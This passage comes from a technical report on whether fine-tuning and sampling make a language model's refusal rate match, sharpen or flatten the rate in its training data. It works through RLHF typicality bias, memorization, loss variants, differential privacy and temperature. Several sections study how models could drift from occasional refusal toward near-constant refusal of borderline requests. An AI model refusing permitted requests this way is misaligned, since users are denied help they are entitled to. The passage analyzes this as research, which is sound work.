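where α is the strength of the bias. When RLHF maximizes this reward, the bias raises the reference probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. Among equally useful responses, the model therefore becomes more concentrated on the ones the reference model already preferred. If α equals β, for example, the exponent is 2, and two responses with odds of 70 to 30 end up at 84.5 to 15.5.

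To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and checked whether the response to which a base model assigned the higher probability also had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5.

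These values are good evidence that raters preferred more predictable text, but they may overstate the bias, because equally correct responses can still differ in clarity, and clearer writing may be both more predictable and more useful. The estimates also can't go directly into the exponent, because they use average log probabilities per token and a rating scale, while the derivation uses the probability of a whole response and the reward scale of RLHF.

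The mechanism could matter most for behaviors with stock phrases. For example, a reference model might refuse half the time, using ten equally likely sentences, and comply half the time, using 1,000 equally likely answers. Each refusal then has a probability of 5 percent and each answer 0.05 percent. If judges find all the responses equally useful and α equals β, squaring the probabilities gives refusals 99 percent of the total. A slight preference for familiar wording could turn an even split into near-constant refusal, even though no judge prefers refusals to answers.

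*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a remedy of the same name that changes the prompt but not the model's weights. For example, a user asks for five jokes with their probabilities instead of asking for one joke. The idea is that the most typical answer to such a request is a varied list. In creative writing, this increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over direct requests, and in one comparison it recovered 66.8 percent of the base model's diversity. The experiments covered newer models than the 2024 work, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet.

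The results suggest that preference training hides some of a model's variety without removing it. Similarly, GPT-4o could describe the spread of survey answers better than it could sample from it. The results don't test whether typicality bias caused the narrowing, because a varied list could help whatever the cause. The method also doesn't change how often the model refuses someone who asks a question and expects one reply.

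## Whether the rate holds within one prompt or only across many

A model can refuse 70 percent of borderline requests in two ways. A variable model has a 70 percent chance of refusing each request, while a fixed model always refuses 70 percent of the requests and never refuses the others. The table shows ten sampled responses from each model to each of ten prompts.

| Refusals in ten samples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
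|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable model | 8 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 70 |
| Fixed model | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 70 |

Both models match a 70 percent training share overall, but users would notice the difference. Someone who sends the same request to the variable model five times will usually get both a refusal and an answer. The fixed model either refuses all five times or answers all five times, like the simulated survey respondents that gave the same answer in all 50 GPT-4o calls.

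Variance makes the distinction exact. Let p be the probability that the model refuses a given prompt. If the overall refusal rate is 70 percent, then

0.7 × 0.3 = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p across prompts.

The first term measures variation within prompts, and the second measures variation between them. The left side is 0.21, which comes entirely from the first term for the variable model and entirely from the second for the fixed model. Most real models fall in between. If a model refuses half the prompts 90 percent of the time and the other half 50 percent of the time, the first term is 0.17 and the second is 0.04.

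Linguists use entropy to make the same distinction. *The cognitive roots of regularization in language* (Ferdinand, Kirby and Smith, 2017) compares the entropy of a set of word forms overall with their entropy once the context is known. Applying this comparison to refusals gives an overall entropy of 0.88 bits for both models. Once the prompt is known, the entropy is still 0.88 bits for the variable model but zero for the fixed one. A model could therefore lose all its variation within prompts while its overall rate stayed at 70 percent.

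### Why the training data rarely settles it

An ordinary fine-tuning dataset contains each prompt once, with one response. If 70 percent of the borderline requests in it are refused, the data could come from annotators who would refuse any such request 70 percent of the time, or from annotators who follow a strict rule that covers 70 percent of them. The model has to infer which is true from similar prompts. Suppose 14 of 20 requests about locks were refused. If nothing distinguishes those 14, the best prediction for the next request is a 70 percent chance of refusal. But if all 14 mention somebody else's house and the other 6 don't, a rule based on that detail predicts refusals better.

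Some rules will fit by accident. Suppose a dataset has ten prompts, seven of them with refusals. A random yes-or-no feature present in seven of the ten prompts has a 1 in 120 chance of matching the refusals exactly, so about eight of 1,000 independent features of this kind would match. With 100 prompts and 70 refusals, it is practically impossible for any single feature to match by accident, though combinations of features can still pick out individual examples.

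A model might, for example, learn to refuse every request that begins with "How". If 70 percent of new requests also begin that way, its overall refusal rate will be right, and checking only that rate won't reveal the mistake. Other rules reflect real but unintended patterns in the training data, such as more frequent refusals of chemistry questions because a strict annotator happened to handle them all.

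### Image classifiers that reproduce wrong labels

Experiments with image classifiers show what a network can do when each example has only one label. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) relabeled the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, as "animal" or "object". They changed each cat's label to "object" with 30 percent probability, then trained a network until it reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones.

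Only 3 percent of the labels were wrong, and no label identified any animal as a cat. The network still labeled roughly 30 percent of the cats in new photographs as objects, and it made few such errors on other animals. When the researchers mislabeled 30 percent of dogs as cats, a network trained the same way mislabeled roughly 30 percent of new dogs.

This is matching, even though sharpening would have been more accurate. Most cats in the training data were labeled "animal", so the most accurate policy was to call every cat an animal. In another test, Nakkiran and Bansal varied the share of wrong labels in one class from 0 to 100 percent. Once that share passed 50 percent, the most accurate classifier would have switched from never giving the wrong label to always giving it. The network instead gave the wrong label at a rate close to the training share throughout. *Understanding and Utilizing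 Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (2019) had already proposed that a network confuses classes on new images at the rates found in its training labels.

Nakkiran and Bansal conjecture that the match holds for any grouping of the inputs that the network could learn. Let L(x) be the group to which input x belongs, f(x) the classifier's label and y the label in the data. They call L a "distinguishable feature" if the same kind of network could learn to predict L(x) from the same number of examples with an error of at most ε. They conjecture that the total variation distance between the distributions of (L(x), f(x)) and (L(x), y) is then also at most ε.

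AlexNet, an early image network, labeled about the right share of dogs as terriers, although it was often wrong about which ones. It correctly identified only 56.5 percent of the photographs in ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, but it could tell dogs from everything else with 98.4 percent accuracy. Terriers made up 22.4 percent of the dogs, and AlexNet labeled 20.9 percent of the dogs as terriers. Similarly, if a model can recognize borderline requests, the conjecture predicts that it will refuse 70 percent of them. If the model can also distinguish requests about locks from those about chemicals, the conjecture predicts that its refusal rate on each topic will match the training data, but not whether it will refuse a particular request.

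The classifiers in these experiments behaved like the fixed model. Each always gave the same photograph the same label, so the 30 percent rate appeared only across many cat photographs. Nakkiran and Bansal suggest that the rate may also hold for a single photograph across training runs. If 20 percent of dog photographs are mislabeled and a researcher trains many networks, each on a fresh sample of the data, about 20 percent of the networks should mislabel any given dog. Their preliminary experiments support this. For refusals, it would mean that retraining on new examples changes which requests the model refuses but not how many.

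The match has several known limits:

- A simpler network that could not tell cats from dogs did not reproduce the errors on cats.
- A network that stopped training early had not yet fitted the wrong labels, and it did not reproduce them on new images either.
- Groups of networks that vote on each label came much closer to the most accurate classifier, because voting turns a 70 percent majority into near-certainty.

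Nakkiran and Bansal prove the conjecture, under mild conditions, only for a method that copies the label of the most similar training example. They also looked only at final labels, not the probabilities behind them, which matter for language models because their outputs are sampled. An image classifier that gives "animal" a probability of 70 percent always answers "animal", while a language model that gives refusing the same probability can refuse in seven samples out of ten. A language model could therefore match the rate in its data within each prompt after light training, but only across prompts once it has memorized individual examples.

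### Calibration over kinds of answer

A later theory deals directly with language models' probabilities. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sort a model's possible responses into classes by meaning and add up the probability in each class. The model is calibrated if the probability of the most likely class equals how often that class is right. For example, across all prompts where the most likely class has a probability of 70 percent, that class should match the reference response 70 percent of the time.

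They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of a certain kind would reduce its expected loss. These adjustments raise or lower the probability of every response in the most likely class by an amount that depends only on the model's confidence. Cross-entropy training should therefore produce calibration if the adjustments are easy to learn. They are easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it writes the first token, how its answers will be distributed among the classes. This seems likely for refusals, which usually begin in the opening words.

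A well-calibrated model can't treat chance as a strict rule, but it may make the opposite mistake. If annotators refuse each request with a probability of 70 percent, the fixed model is badly calibrated, because it is always certain but agrees with a new annotator only 58 percent of the time. If annotators instead follow a strict rule that leads them to refuse 70 percent of requests, the variable model misses the rule entirely but is still calibrated, because the 70 percent probability it gives to refusal matches the share of requests refused.

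Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory on trivia and mathematics questions, sampling 50 responses to each question at temperature 1. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the base and SFT models were better calibrated than the DPO model, which was significantly miscalibrated. Models were also poorly calibrated in mathematics when they reasoned before answering, since a model can't predict its answer until it has worked through the problem. These questions have correct answers, so the experiments compare confidence with accuracy and don't show whether a model reproduces the behavior frequencies in its fine-tuning data. The results do suggest that SFT doesn't necessarily make a model overconfident on individual prompts.

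### Adults who match and children who regularize

Psychologists have studied the same choice in people. In a classic task, one of two lights flashes at random on each trial, and the more common light flashes 70 percent of the time. Adults predicting each flash soon choose that light about 70 percent of the time, although they would be right more often if they always chose it. Ferdinand and colleagues describe a 1957 experiment by Gardner in which adults matched a 70/30 split between two lights but, with three lights, chose the most common one more often than it flashed.

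Hudson Kam and Newport (2009), in *Getting it right by getting it wrong*, found a similar pattern in language learning. They taught adults an invented language in which a noun came with its main determiner, a small word like "the", 60 percent of the time and with a randomly chosen alternative otherwise. With two alternatives, adults used the main determiner only slightly too often, but with 16 rare alternatives they used it almost 90 percent of the time. When each rare determiner instead belonged to particular nouns, adults reproduced the same frequencies fairly accurately. This exaggeration therefore appeared only when the alternatives were unpredictable as well as rare.

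The researchers then taught a simpler language to children aged five to seven and to a few adults. On average, the two age groups used the main determiner about equally often, but the individual results were very different. The table covers the learners who heard the determiner inconsistently. A learner counts as consistent if at most one of their phrases broke the pattern.

| Learners | Always used the main determiner | Never used a determiner | Followed another pattern | Varied |
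|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 children | 8 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 adults | 0 | 2 | 0 | 10 |

Most of the children had regularized the language, but in different directions, so their average looked like matching. One child used the determiner with objects and never with subjects, a rule with no basis in the sentences the child had heard. Regularizing did not always mean favoring the more common form, since several children had settled on leaving the determiner out, which was less common or did not occur at all in the sentences they heard.

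Each child in this experiment is comparable to one training run, not to one prompt. The average refusal rate across many fine-tuned models could match the rate in the training data even if each model either always refused or always complied. A developer who trained only one model would then get one of those extremes.

It is still uncertain why children regularize more than adults. A common explanation is that children have less memory, but *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* notes that memory limits do not necessarily make people regularize.

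Mandelshtam and Komarova (2014), in *When learners surpass their models*, show that a very simple learner can use the more common of two forms more often than it hears it. Each time the learner hears a form, it raises that form's probability by a fixed step of 1/L and lowers the other's by the same amount, stopping at 0 and 1. If it hears one form 70 percent of the time, it ends up using that form 70 percent of the time on average when L is 1, 92.5 percent when L is 10 and more than 99 percent when L is 100. SFT avoids this exaggeration because its steps shrink as the model comes to expect an example.

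People can also infer from the input whether variation occurs within each item or only across items. According to *Rational and Flexible Adaptation of Sentence Production to Ongoing Language Experience*, Wonnacott and colleagues taught adults invented languages whose verbs could appear in two sentence structures. Learners tended to reproduce each verb's own pattern if most verbs appeared in only one structure, but were more willing to use a verb in a structure they had never heard it in if most verbs alternated. A fine-tuning dataset that repeated some prompts with both refusals and answers might give a model similar evidence that responses can vary within a prompt.

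### The same tests on GPT-4o and o3-mini

In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) gave one of these artificial-language tests to GPT-4o and o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained for explicit reasoning. The models read short paragraphs containing nine invented nouns. Some nouns formed their plural with "-ka", and each of the others had its own ending. The models then had to supply plurals for six new nouns.

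One version had five regular nouns and four exceptions, and the other had three regular nouns and six exceptions. These numbers come from the Tolerance Principle, a theory of how children learn rules. As *The threshold of rule productivity in infants* explains, the theory predicts that a learner will adopt a rule for N words only if the rule has at most N/ln N exceptions, which is 4.1 for nine words.

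| Use of "-ka" | 5 regular, 4 exceptions | 3 regular, 6 exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of plurals in the input | 75.5% | 59.2% |
| Human adults | 65% | 51.7% |
| Human children | 91.7% | 16.9% |
| o3-mini | 75.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 41.7% | 5.0% |

On average, o3-mini matched the input almost exactly. But when Ma and Xu plotted its 15 runs per version separately, the runs fell into two clusters. Some used "-ka" every time, and others used it rarely or never. Ma and Xu interpret this as the kind of probability matching that adults show. "Matching across runs" is a better description, because a run that always uses "-ka" doesn't reproduce a 75 percent rate. The adults in this test also varied widely, with some always using "-ka" and others seldom or never.

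The adults who learned determiners behaved differently, perhaps because determiners varied at random with the same noun, while each invented noun in the plural task had only one plural. Learners in the plural task had to decide whether "-ka" was the general rule, and once they had decided, they had no reason to vary their answers.

GPT-4o's rate was far below the input share in both versions, and none of its runs used "-ka" every time. Its low rates are hard to explain as either matching the input share or favoring the majority form. The comparison between the models is uneven because GPT-4o ran at temperature 0, which removes nearly all random variation between runs with the same prompt. Both models learned from text in the prompt, with no change to their weights, so the test is only an analogy for fine-tuning.

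### Sampling each prompt more than once

With one response per prompt, a researcher can't tell the variable model from the fixed one. Two responses per prompt are enough to estimate how much of the variation is within prompts and how much is between them, provided there are many prompts. On average, the share of prompts whose two responses differ is twice the mean of p(1 − p), which is 42 percent for the variable model and zero for the fixed one.

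*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) reports both kinds of measurement for real refusals. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to each of four open models 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The last column gives the share of prompts that a model would have refused all 20 times if it had refused every prompt with the same probability.

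| Model | Overall refusal rate | Prompts with the same label all 20 times | Expected if all prompts were alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 78.5% | 81.6% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 72.7% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3% | 73.7% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.5% | 72.3% | 21% |

All four models were much closer to the fixed pattern. This is unsurprising, since the requests ranged from plainly dangerous ones to song lyrics and call for different responses. Results were less stable for ambiguous requests. For Llama, Larsen found that 89 percent of the 112 requests involving copyright got the same label in fewer than 16 of 20 samples. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were that unstable. The same model can therefore be nearly fixed on clear cases and variable on borderline ones, and neither pattern is visible in its overall refusal rate.

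Some of the measured variation comes from the labeling. When Larsen used a different model as the judge, the share of Llama's prompts whose labels changed rose from 27 to 32 percent. Even at temperature 0, between 5 and 12 percent of prompts changed label across seeds. Larsen attributes this to small numerical differences in the hardware and to inconsistent judging.

Identifying the unstable prompts takes more samples than estimating their overall share. If the model answers a prompt 5 percent of the time, ten samples will all be refusals about 60 percent of the time. These measurements also can't show whether the models copied their data, because Larsen did not have the training shares. To test that, a researcher would need several responses from the model and several independent responses to each training prompt, because a prompt with only one training response has no rate for the model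 to match.

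## When supervised fine-tuning overshoots its data

Supervised fine-tuning can miss a 70/30 split even when no preference training follows. The model may memorize its examples, one behavior may be easier to predict than the other, or the model may be unable to tell apart prompts that call for different responses. Each can change the refusal rate, but none consistently makes the majority behavior more common. The clearest cause of a shift from 70 percent to near-certainty is a training rule that limits how much any one example can change the model. Chance also matters on small datasets and may explain why one of the survey models that Skobelev and colleagues trained lost variety early on.

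### Certainty about memorized examples

When a prompt has only one response in the training data, the loss on that prompt is lowest if the model is certain of the response. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes this as training toward a one-hot target, which gives the observed token a probability of 1 and every other token 0.

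Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, describe how a single training update raises the observed token's score and lowers every other token's score in proportion to its current probability. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the third is the observed one, their scores change by −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1, multiplied by the learning rate. The changes shrink as the third token becomes more likely, but they never reach zero, so repeated passes concentrate the probability on it. This applies only to contexts with one observed answer, since examples with different answers would counteract this concentration.

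A larger dataset doesn't necessarily prevent memorization. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Olmo 3 models predicted nearly every training token correctly after 16 passes, whether the dataset had 200 examples or 3,200. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that models that memorize their training data can keep stable accuracy on new questions while their perplexity, a measure based on the average loss per token, rises rapidly and their calibration and output variety get worse. One would expect this pattern from models that still choose the same answers but give the alternatives too little probability.

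Such overconfidence raises the overall refusal rate only if the model is already more likely than not, but not certain, to refuse most new prompts. The table shows three models that each refuse 70 percent of new requests, and what happens to that rate if further training multiplies their log-odds of refusal on every prompt.

| Refusal probabilities before further training | Log-odds doubled | Log-odds tripled |
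|---|---|---|
| 70% on every prompt | 84% | 93% |
| 90% on half the prompts, 50% on the other half | 74% | 75% |
| 100% on 70% of prompts, 0% on the rest | 70% | 70% |

Memorization can therefore leave the overall rate where it was, as it did in the image classifiers trained on wrong labels.

### A loss that eases off early

Li and colleagues propose Game-theoretic Entropy Maximization (GEM) to keep probability on the alternatives. In its simplest form, training moves score only from the model's most likely wrong token to the observed token, and stops once the observed token is the most likely. The version they tested replaces this hard stop with a setting called beta, which is unrelated to the penalty in preference fine-tuning. At a beta of 1, GEM is ordinary cross-entropy training. Lower values concentrate the updates on likely wrong tokens and leave the unlikely ones mostly unchanged.

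Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B for three passes over responses written by other models, using a beta of 0.7. Its output entropy was 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with cross-entropy. Two common remedies for overfitting barely changed the cross-entropy result. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, gave 0.41, and adding noise to the model's input gave 0.43. GEM did about as well as cross-entropy when each model wrote one response. With 100 attempts at each programming problem, the GEM model solved 82.5 percent of the problems and the cross-entropy model solved 75.5 percent.

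But higher entropy doesn't mean a closer match to the data. Li and colleagues did not compare either figure with the entropy of the training responses, so their experiment can't show that cross-entropy made the model sharper than its data. GEM's own optimum is flatter than the data, because it raises the data's probabilities to the power beta and rescales them. If one token determined whether the model refused, a beta of 0.7 would lower a refusal rate of 70 percent in the training data to 64 percent in the model, and raise a rate of 5 percent to 11 percent.

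Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that GEM is equivalent to cross-entropy training on the model's probabilities after sharpening them with a temperature of beta. With beta at 0.7, the optimum is the same as training normally and then sampling at a temperature of 1/0.7, or about 1.4. They add that fine-tuning stops before this optimum in practice, so the two procedures produce different models.

The equivalence also implies that GEM slows memorization but doesn't prevent it. If the only observed response to a prompt is a refusal, the loss is still lowest when the model always refuses. But once the model refuses 90 percent of the time, another pass over that refusal raises the log-odds of refusing with a strength of 0.04, compared with 0.10 under cross-entropy. At 99 percent, the strengths are 0.0014 under GEM and 0.01 under cross-entropy.

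### Rare patterns and forgetting

Klypa and Cherednichenko say models lose variety because they neglect rare patterns and forget some of what they learned in pretraining. To address the first problem, they tried focal loss, which gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts well, so rarer ones count for more. Their own method, Tempered Focal (TOFU) loss, combines this weighting with GEM.

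They fine-tuned six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca, a set of instructions with example responses. They used Self-BLEU, a score from 0 to 100, to measure how much the wording of several responses to one prompt overlaps, and had another language model grade quality from 0 to 5. The table shows averages over the six models.

| Training | Overlap, stories | Quality, stories | Overlap, short instructions | Quality, short instructions |
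|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 3.4 | 16.1 | 3.6 |
| Cross-entropy | 23.4 | 4.6 | 43.6 | 4.1 |
| Focal loss | 15.7 | 4.5 | 27.8 | 4.0 |
| GEM | 13.2 | 4.4 | 25.9 | 4.0 |
| TOFU | 12.0 | 4.4 | 20.9 | 4.0 |

Cross-entropy training more than doubled the overlap on short instructions, and the other losses avoided much of that increase with slightly lower quality. Klypa and Cherednichenko take the focal-loss result as support for their claim about rare patterns. This support is weak because focal loss would make outputs more varied even if cross-entropy training had matched the data exactly. On the 70/30 dataset, for example, focal loss with an exponent of 2, which is within the usual range, is lowest at a refusal rate of about 58 percent rather than 70. The study also compares each model with an earlier version of that model and not with the Alpaca responses, so the extra overlap under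 cross-entropy could come from overshooting the data or from copying it.

### When a closer fit brings less variety

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* that, across model sizes and training settings, the models that best predicted held-out fine-tuning responses produced the least varied output. If memorization were the main reason for narrow output, these models should have predicted held-out responses badly. Adding training examples reduced variety further, although more data should reduce both memorization and chance errors. Both results suggest that the models were copying data that was itself narrow, as the Olmo 3 line that learned from two teacher models did.

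Springer and colleagues want to keep the range of subjects a model learned in pretraining and change only how it writes about them. They place short annotations, such as a topic and a type of action, before each pretraining document. During fine-tuning, they give the model annotations for the example responses but exclude those annotations from the loss, so fine-tuning doesn't directly train the model to predict the examples' narrow range of topics. The finished model first writes an annotation for a new prompt and then a response that fits it. The drop in diversity was up to six times smaller than with ordinary SFT. For stories, a model with 2.5 billion parameters closed about 85 percent of the diversity gap to its base model.

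This method preserves the pretraining distribution, so it would not help a developer who wants the model to match the fine-tuning data. If the annotations recorded whether each response refuses, the model would tend to keep the refusal rate it learned in pretraining, and the 70 percent share would have little influence.

### When one answer is easier to predict

Training can also favor a behavior for reasons other than its frequency. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that matched the data would split its probability evenly between the two.

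Comparing the correct solution with a single wrong one would be misleading. Suppose an error can take 12 forms, and a model gives half its probability to the correct solution and splits the other half evenly among the errors. The correct solution is then 12 times as likely as any particular error, although the model is equally likely to be right or wrong. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of every error that the program generating the problems could have produced. Comparing a stock refusal with one particular compliant answer would have the same flaw.

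When the errors in the data were random, the largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solutions 59 percent of the probability. (The figure would have been 78 percent if only the error that appeared in the data were counted.) When a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem, the correct solutions received 48.8 percent, or 49.3 percent when all the solutions had the same length. The models did not give correct answers more probability than consistently wrong ones.

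Smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions, even over random errors. They also gave some probability to solutions that never appeared in the data, which could hide a small preference. Models can also prefer correct solutions to those that follow a consistent false rule. When such a rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem, the correct solutions received 55.6 percent.

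Krestnikov then tested models with up to 3 billion parameters on problems they had not seen. The share of correct solutions was 54 to 57 percent against random errors, about 50 percent against errors that followed a single rule, and 43 to 45 percent when a visible digit in the problem determined which of several errors appeared. Errors therefore seem to take a larger share when a model can predict them from the problem. Krestnikov's earlier explanation was that models prefer the set of answers with the shorter description, but the revised paper withdraws the claim that this preference grows as the false rule gets longer.

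When the training data was split 50/50 between correct solutions and random errors, Krestnikov's models favored the correct solution, multiplying its odds by about 1.4. The same shift in odds would raise a 70 percent refusal rate to 77 percent if refusals were easier to predict than compliance, and lower it to 62 percent if compliance were easier. Refusals would be more predictable if annotators followed a consistent rule than if they decided case by case. These figures are only a rough guide to fine-tuning, since Krestnikov's models started from random weights.

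The easier behavior can also be the rarer one. When correct solutions made up 20 percent of the data and random errors made up the rest, the model gave the correct solutions 36 percent of the probability, or about 31 percent among solutions of equal length, so its split was more even than the data's.

One other result resembles sharpening but doesn't establish it. When consistently wrong solutions made up 60 percent of the data, the model preferred them in 72 percent of pairs. The 72 percent is the share of pairs in which the wrong solution had the higher probability, not the probability the model gave it. A model that matched the data exactly, giving the wrong solution 60 percent of the probability in every pair, would prefer it in all of them.

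### Limited capacity and smaller groups

In a simple case, a model with too little capacity still produces the minority behavior at its overall rate in the data, but gets the rates for individual groups wrong. Suppose 90 percent of borderline requests concern locks, and annotators refuse 70 percent of them. The other 10 percent concern medicines, and annotators refuse 30 percent of those. A model that can't distinguish the topics minimizes its loss by refusing 66 percent of both. That matches the overall refusal rate in the data but more than doubles the rate for medicines.

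Research on bias amplification studies such differences between groups, though often with measures that don't involve behavior rates. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) compares test errors. It defines amplification as the gap between two groups' errors when one model is trained on both groups, divided by the gap when each group has its own model. If the separate models have errors of 0.10 and 0.14 and the joint model has errors of 0.09 and 0.17, the gap grows from 0.04 to 0.08 and the amplification is 2.

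The theory covers ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes large weights, with an added step for varying the number of parameters. With a strong penalty or brief training, amplification stayed close to 1. With a weak penalty, it was generally above 1 in models with more parameters than training examples and below 1 in models with fewer. Limited capacity and regularization thus tended to prevent amplification, contrary to the intuition that they favor the majority. Large models could amplify the gap even when both groups were the same size.

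Subramonian and colleagues also trained an image classifier on red and green digits, after mislabeling 5 percent of the red ones and 25 percent of the green ones. Its error rates on the two colors were closer together than those of two models trained on one color each, because the cleaner red examples helped it classify green digits.

Fine-tuned language models have far more parameters than training examples, so the theory gives some reason to worry about long training with little regularization. But it can't predict a refusal rate, because a model could refuse exactly 70 percent of requests and still make many more mistakes on one group than on another.

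### Limits on individual examples

SFT matches its data because examples the model assigns low probability produce larger updates than examples it assigns high probability. Capping the size of each example's update weakens this correction. On the 70/30 dataset, the updates then balance at a higher refusal rate than the one in the data.

| Maximum strength of any example | Refusal rate at which the pushes balance |
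|---|---|
| 0.7 or more | 70% |
| 0.5 | 79% |
| 0.3 | 87% |
| 0.1 | 96% |

Differentially private training has such a rule, which protects the people whose data a model learns from. It limits the size of each example's gradient (the change that example would make to the weights) and then adds random noise. The effect is likely smaller than the table shows, because the limit applies to an example's whole gradient, and the choice between refusing and complying contributes only part of that gradient. Many ordinary training runs limit only the average gradient of a batch, which preserves the balance among the examples in it.

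In *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning*, Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned DistilGPT2, an 82-million-parameter model, on Wikipedia text and compared the toxicity of its continuations of prompts about women and about men. The toxicity gap was 0.018 before fine-tuning and 0.016 after ordinary fine-tuning, but between 0.052 and 0.087 after differentially private fine-tuning, which limits the size of each example's gradient. During training, gradients were larger for text with many female words than for text with many male words, and private training widened the difference. They conclude that the limit removed more of what the model could learn from less common associations.

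A simpler explanation is that the model learned less overall from private training, since its perplexity was about 30 to 35, compared with about 20 after ordinary training. That could explain the results of the test for racial and religious stereotypes, in which the model preferred the stereotypical sentence 60.2 percent of the time before fine-tuning, 57.3 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 60.1 percent under the strictest privacy setting. It can't explain the toxicity gap, which grew to several times its starting size. But the gap was smallest under the strictest setting, so it didn't simply increase with privacy protection.

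Adding a copy of the text with male and female words swapped reduced the extra bias from private training. This fits the explanation based on rare examples, because limiting each example's influence favors neither of two equally common patterns. The experiment didn't measure how often a model produces a behavior, so it doesn't test the predicted jump from 70 percent to 96 percent.

### Gender gaps in OLMo

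In one study, the exaggeration was already present before fine-tuning. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared how often male and female words appear with 220 occupations in OLMo 7B's pretraining data and in more than 3 million texts from the base model, its SFT version and its Instruct version, which also had DPO. The table gives the average distance from an even split between men and women, where 0.25 means a 75/25 split.

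| Source of the text | Average distance from an even split |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 0.25 |
| Base model | 0.35 |
| SFT version | 0.21 |
| Instruct version | 0.25 |

The base model had a wider gender gap than its data. Thaler and colleagues also measured the direction of the change by subtracting the share of women in the data from the share in the model's texts. Women's share fell by 7 points in construction, where the data already favored men, and by nearly 6 points in personal care, where the data favored women. The second drop brought the base model closer to an even split in personal care. Part of the change was therefore a shift toward men rather than an increase in whichever majority the data contained.

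The counting method may also have widened the gap. Thaler and colleagues counted gendered words in individual sentences of the data, but for the models' output they discarded any text that contained both male and female words. Suppose each text mentions two people, and each is independently a man with a probability of 70 percent. Then 49 percent of texts mention only men and 9 percent mention only women, so discarding the mixed texts raises the male share from 70 to 84 percent. The effect would be smaller if most texts described one person. Low-temperature sampling is a less likely cause, because the results changed little across four sampling settings, including a temperature of 1 with no sampling filter.

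Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raised women's share in most sectors. This looks broadly like copying, because the fine-tuning data, with 61 percent male words, was more balanced than the pretraining data. But in installation and repair, for example, the SFT model's texts were more than three-quarters male, even though the fine-tuning data had slightly more female than male words. The base model completed unfinished sentences while the tuned models answered questions, so the prompts may explain some of the difference between them.

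### When each effect should be large

| Cause | Larger effect | Smaller effect | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | Many passes, one response per prompt | Few passes, several responses to the same prompt | More certainty on each prompt; the overall rate may not change |
| One behavior easier to predict | One behavior follows a learnable rule and the other is erratic | Both behaviors equally predictable | Toward the easier behavior, common or rare |
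| Prompts the model can't tell apart | Small model, groups with very different rates | Large model, groups with similar rates | Small groups move toward the rate of large ones |
| Limits on each example | Strict limits, lopsided data | No limits, or an even split | Toward the majority |

Training a second model on reversed shares, with 30 percent refusals, also helps to separate some of these causes. A strict limit on each example would now push the refusal rate down to about 4 percent at a maximum strength of 0.1. If refusals were easier to predict, the rate would be too high in both models, at about 77 percent with the original data and 38 percent with the reversed data. Measuring the loss on new requests after every pass helps to check for memorization. If that loss rises while the model becomes more certain on each prompt, the extra passes are the likely cause.

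## How sampling settings change the rate

A model that has a 70 percent chance of refusing a request after training may still refuse nearly every time in use, because the program that runs it can adjust the probabilities before drawing each token. The usual adjustments favor likely tokens. Their effect on a behavior depends on how many ways the model can word it, so they can also raise the rate of a minority behavior.

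### Temperature and a single choice

Dividing every score by a temperature T has the same effect as raising each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Suppose a single token decides whether the model refuses, and the trained probability of the refusing token is p. The refusal rate is then

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)).

The log-odds of refusing are the gap between the two tokens' scores, so dividing the scores by T also divides the log-odds by T. The log-odds multiplier from sampling is therefore 1/T. For a choice that the model learned at exactly 70 percent, the rates are:

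| Temperature | Log-odds multiplier | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 60.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 70% |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 84.5% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 96.7% |
| 0 | infinite | 100% |

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so programs instead take the most likely token at each step, which is called greedy decoding.

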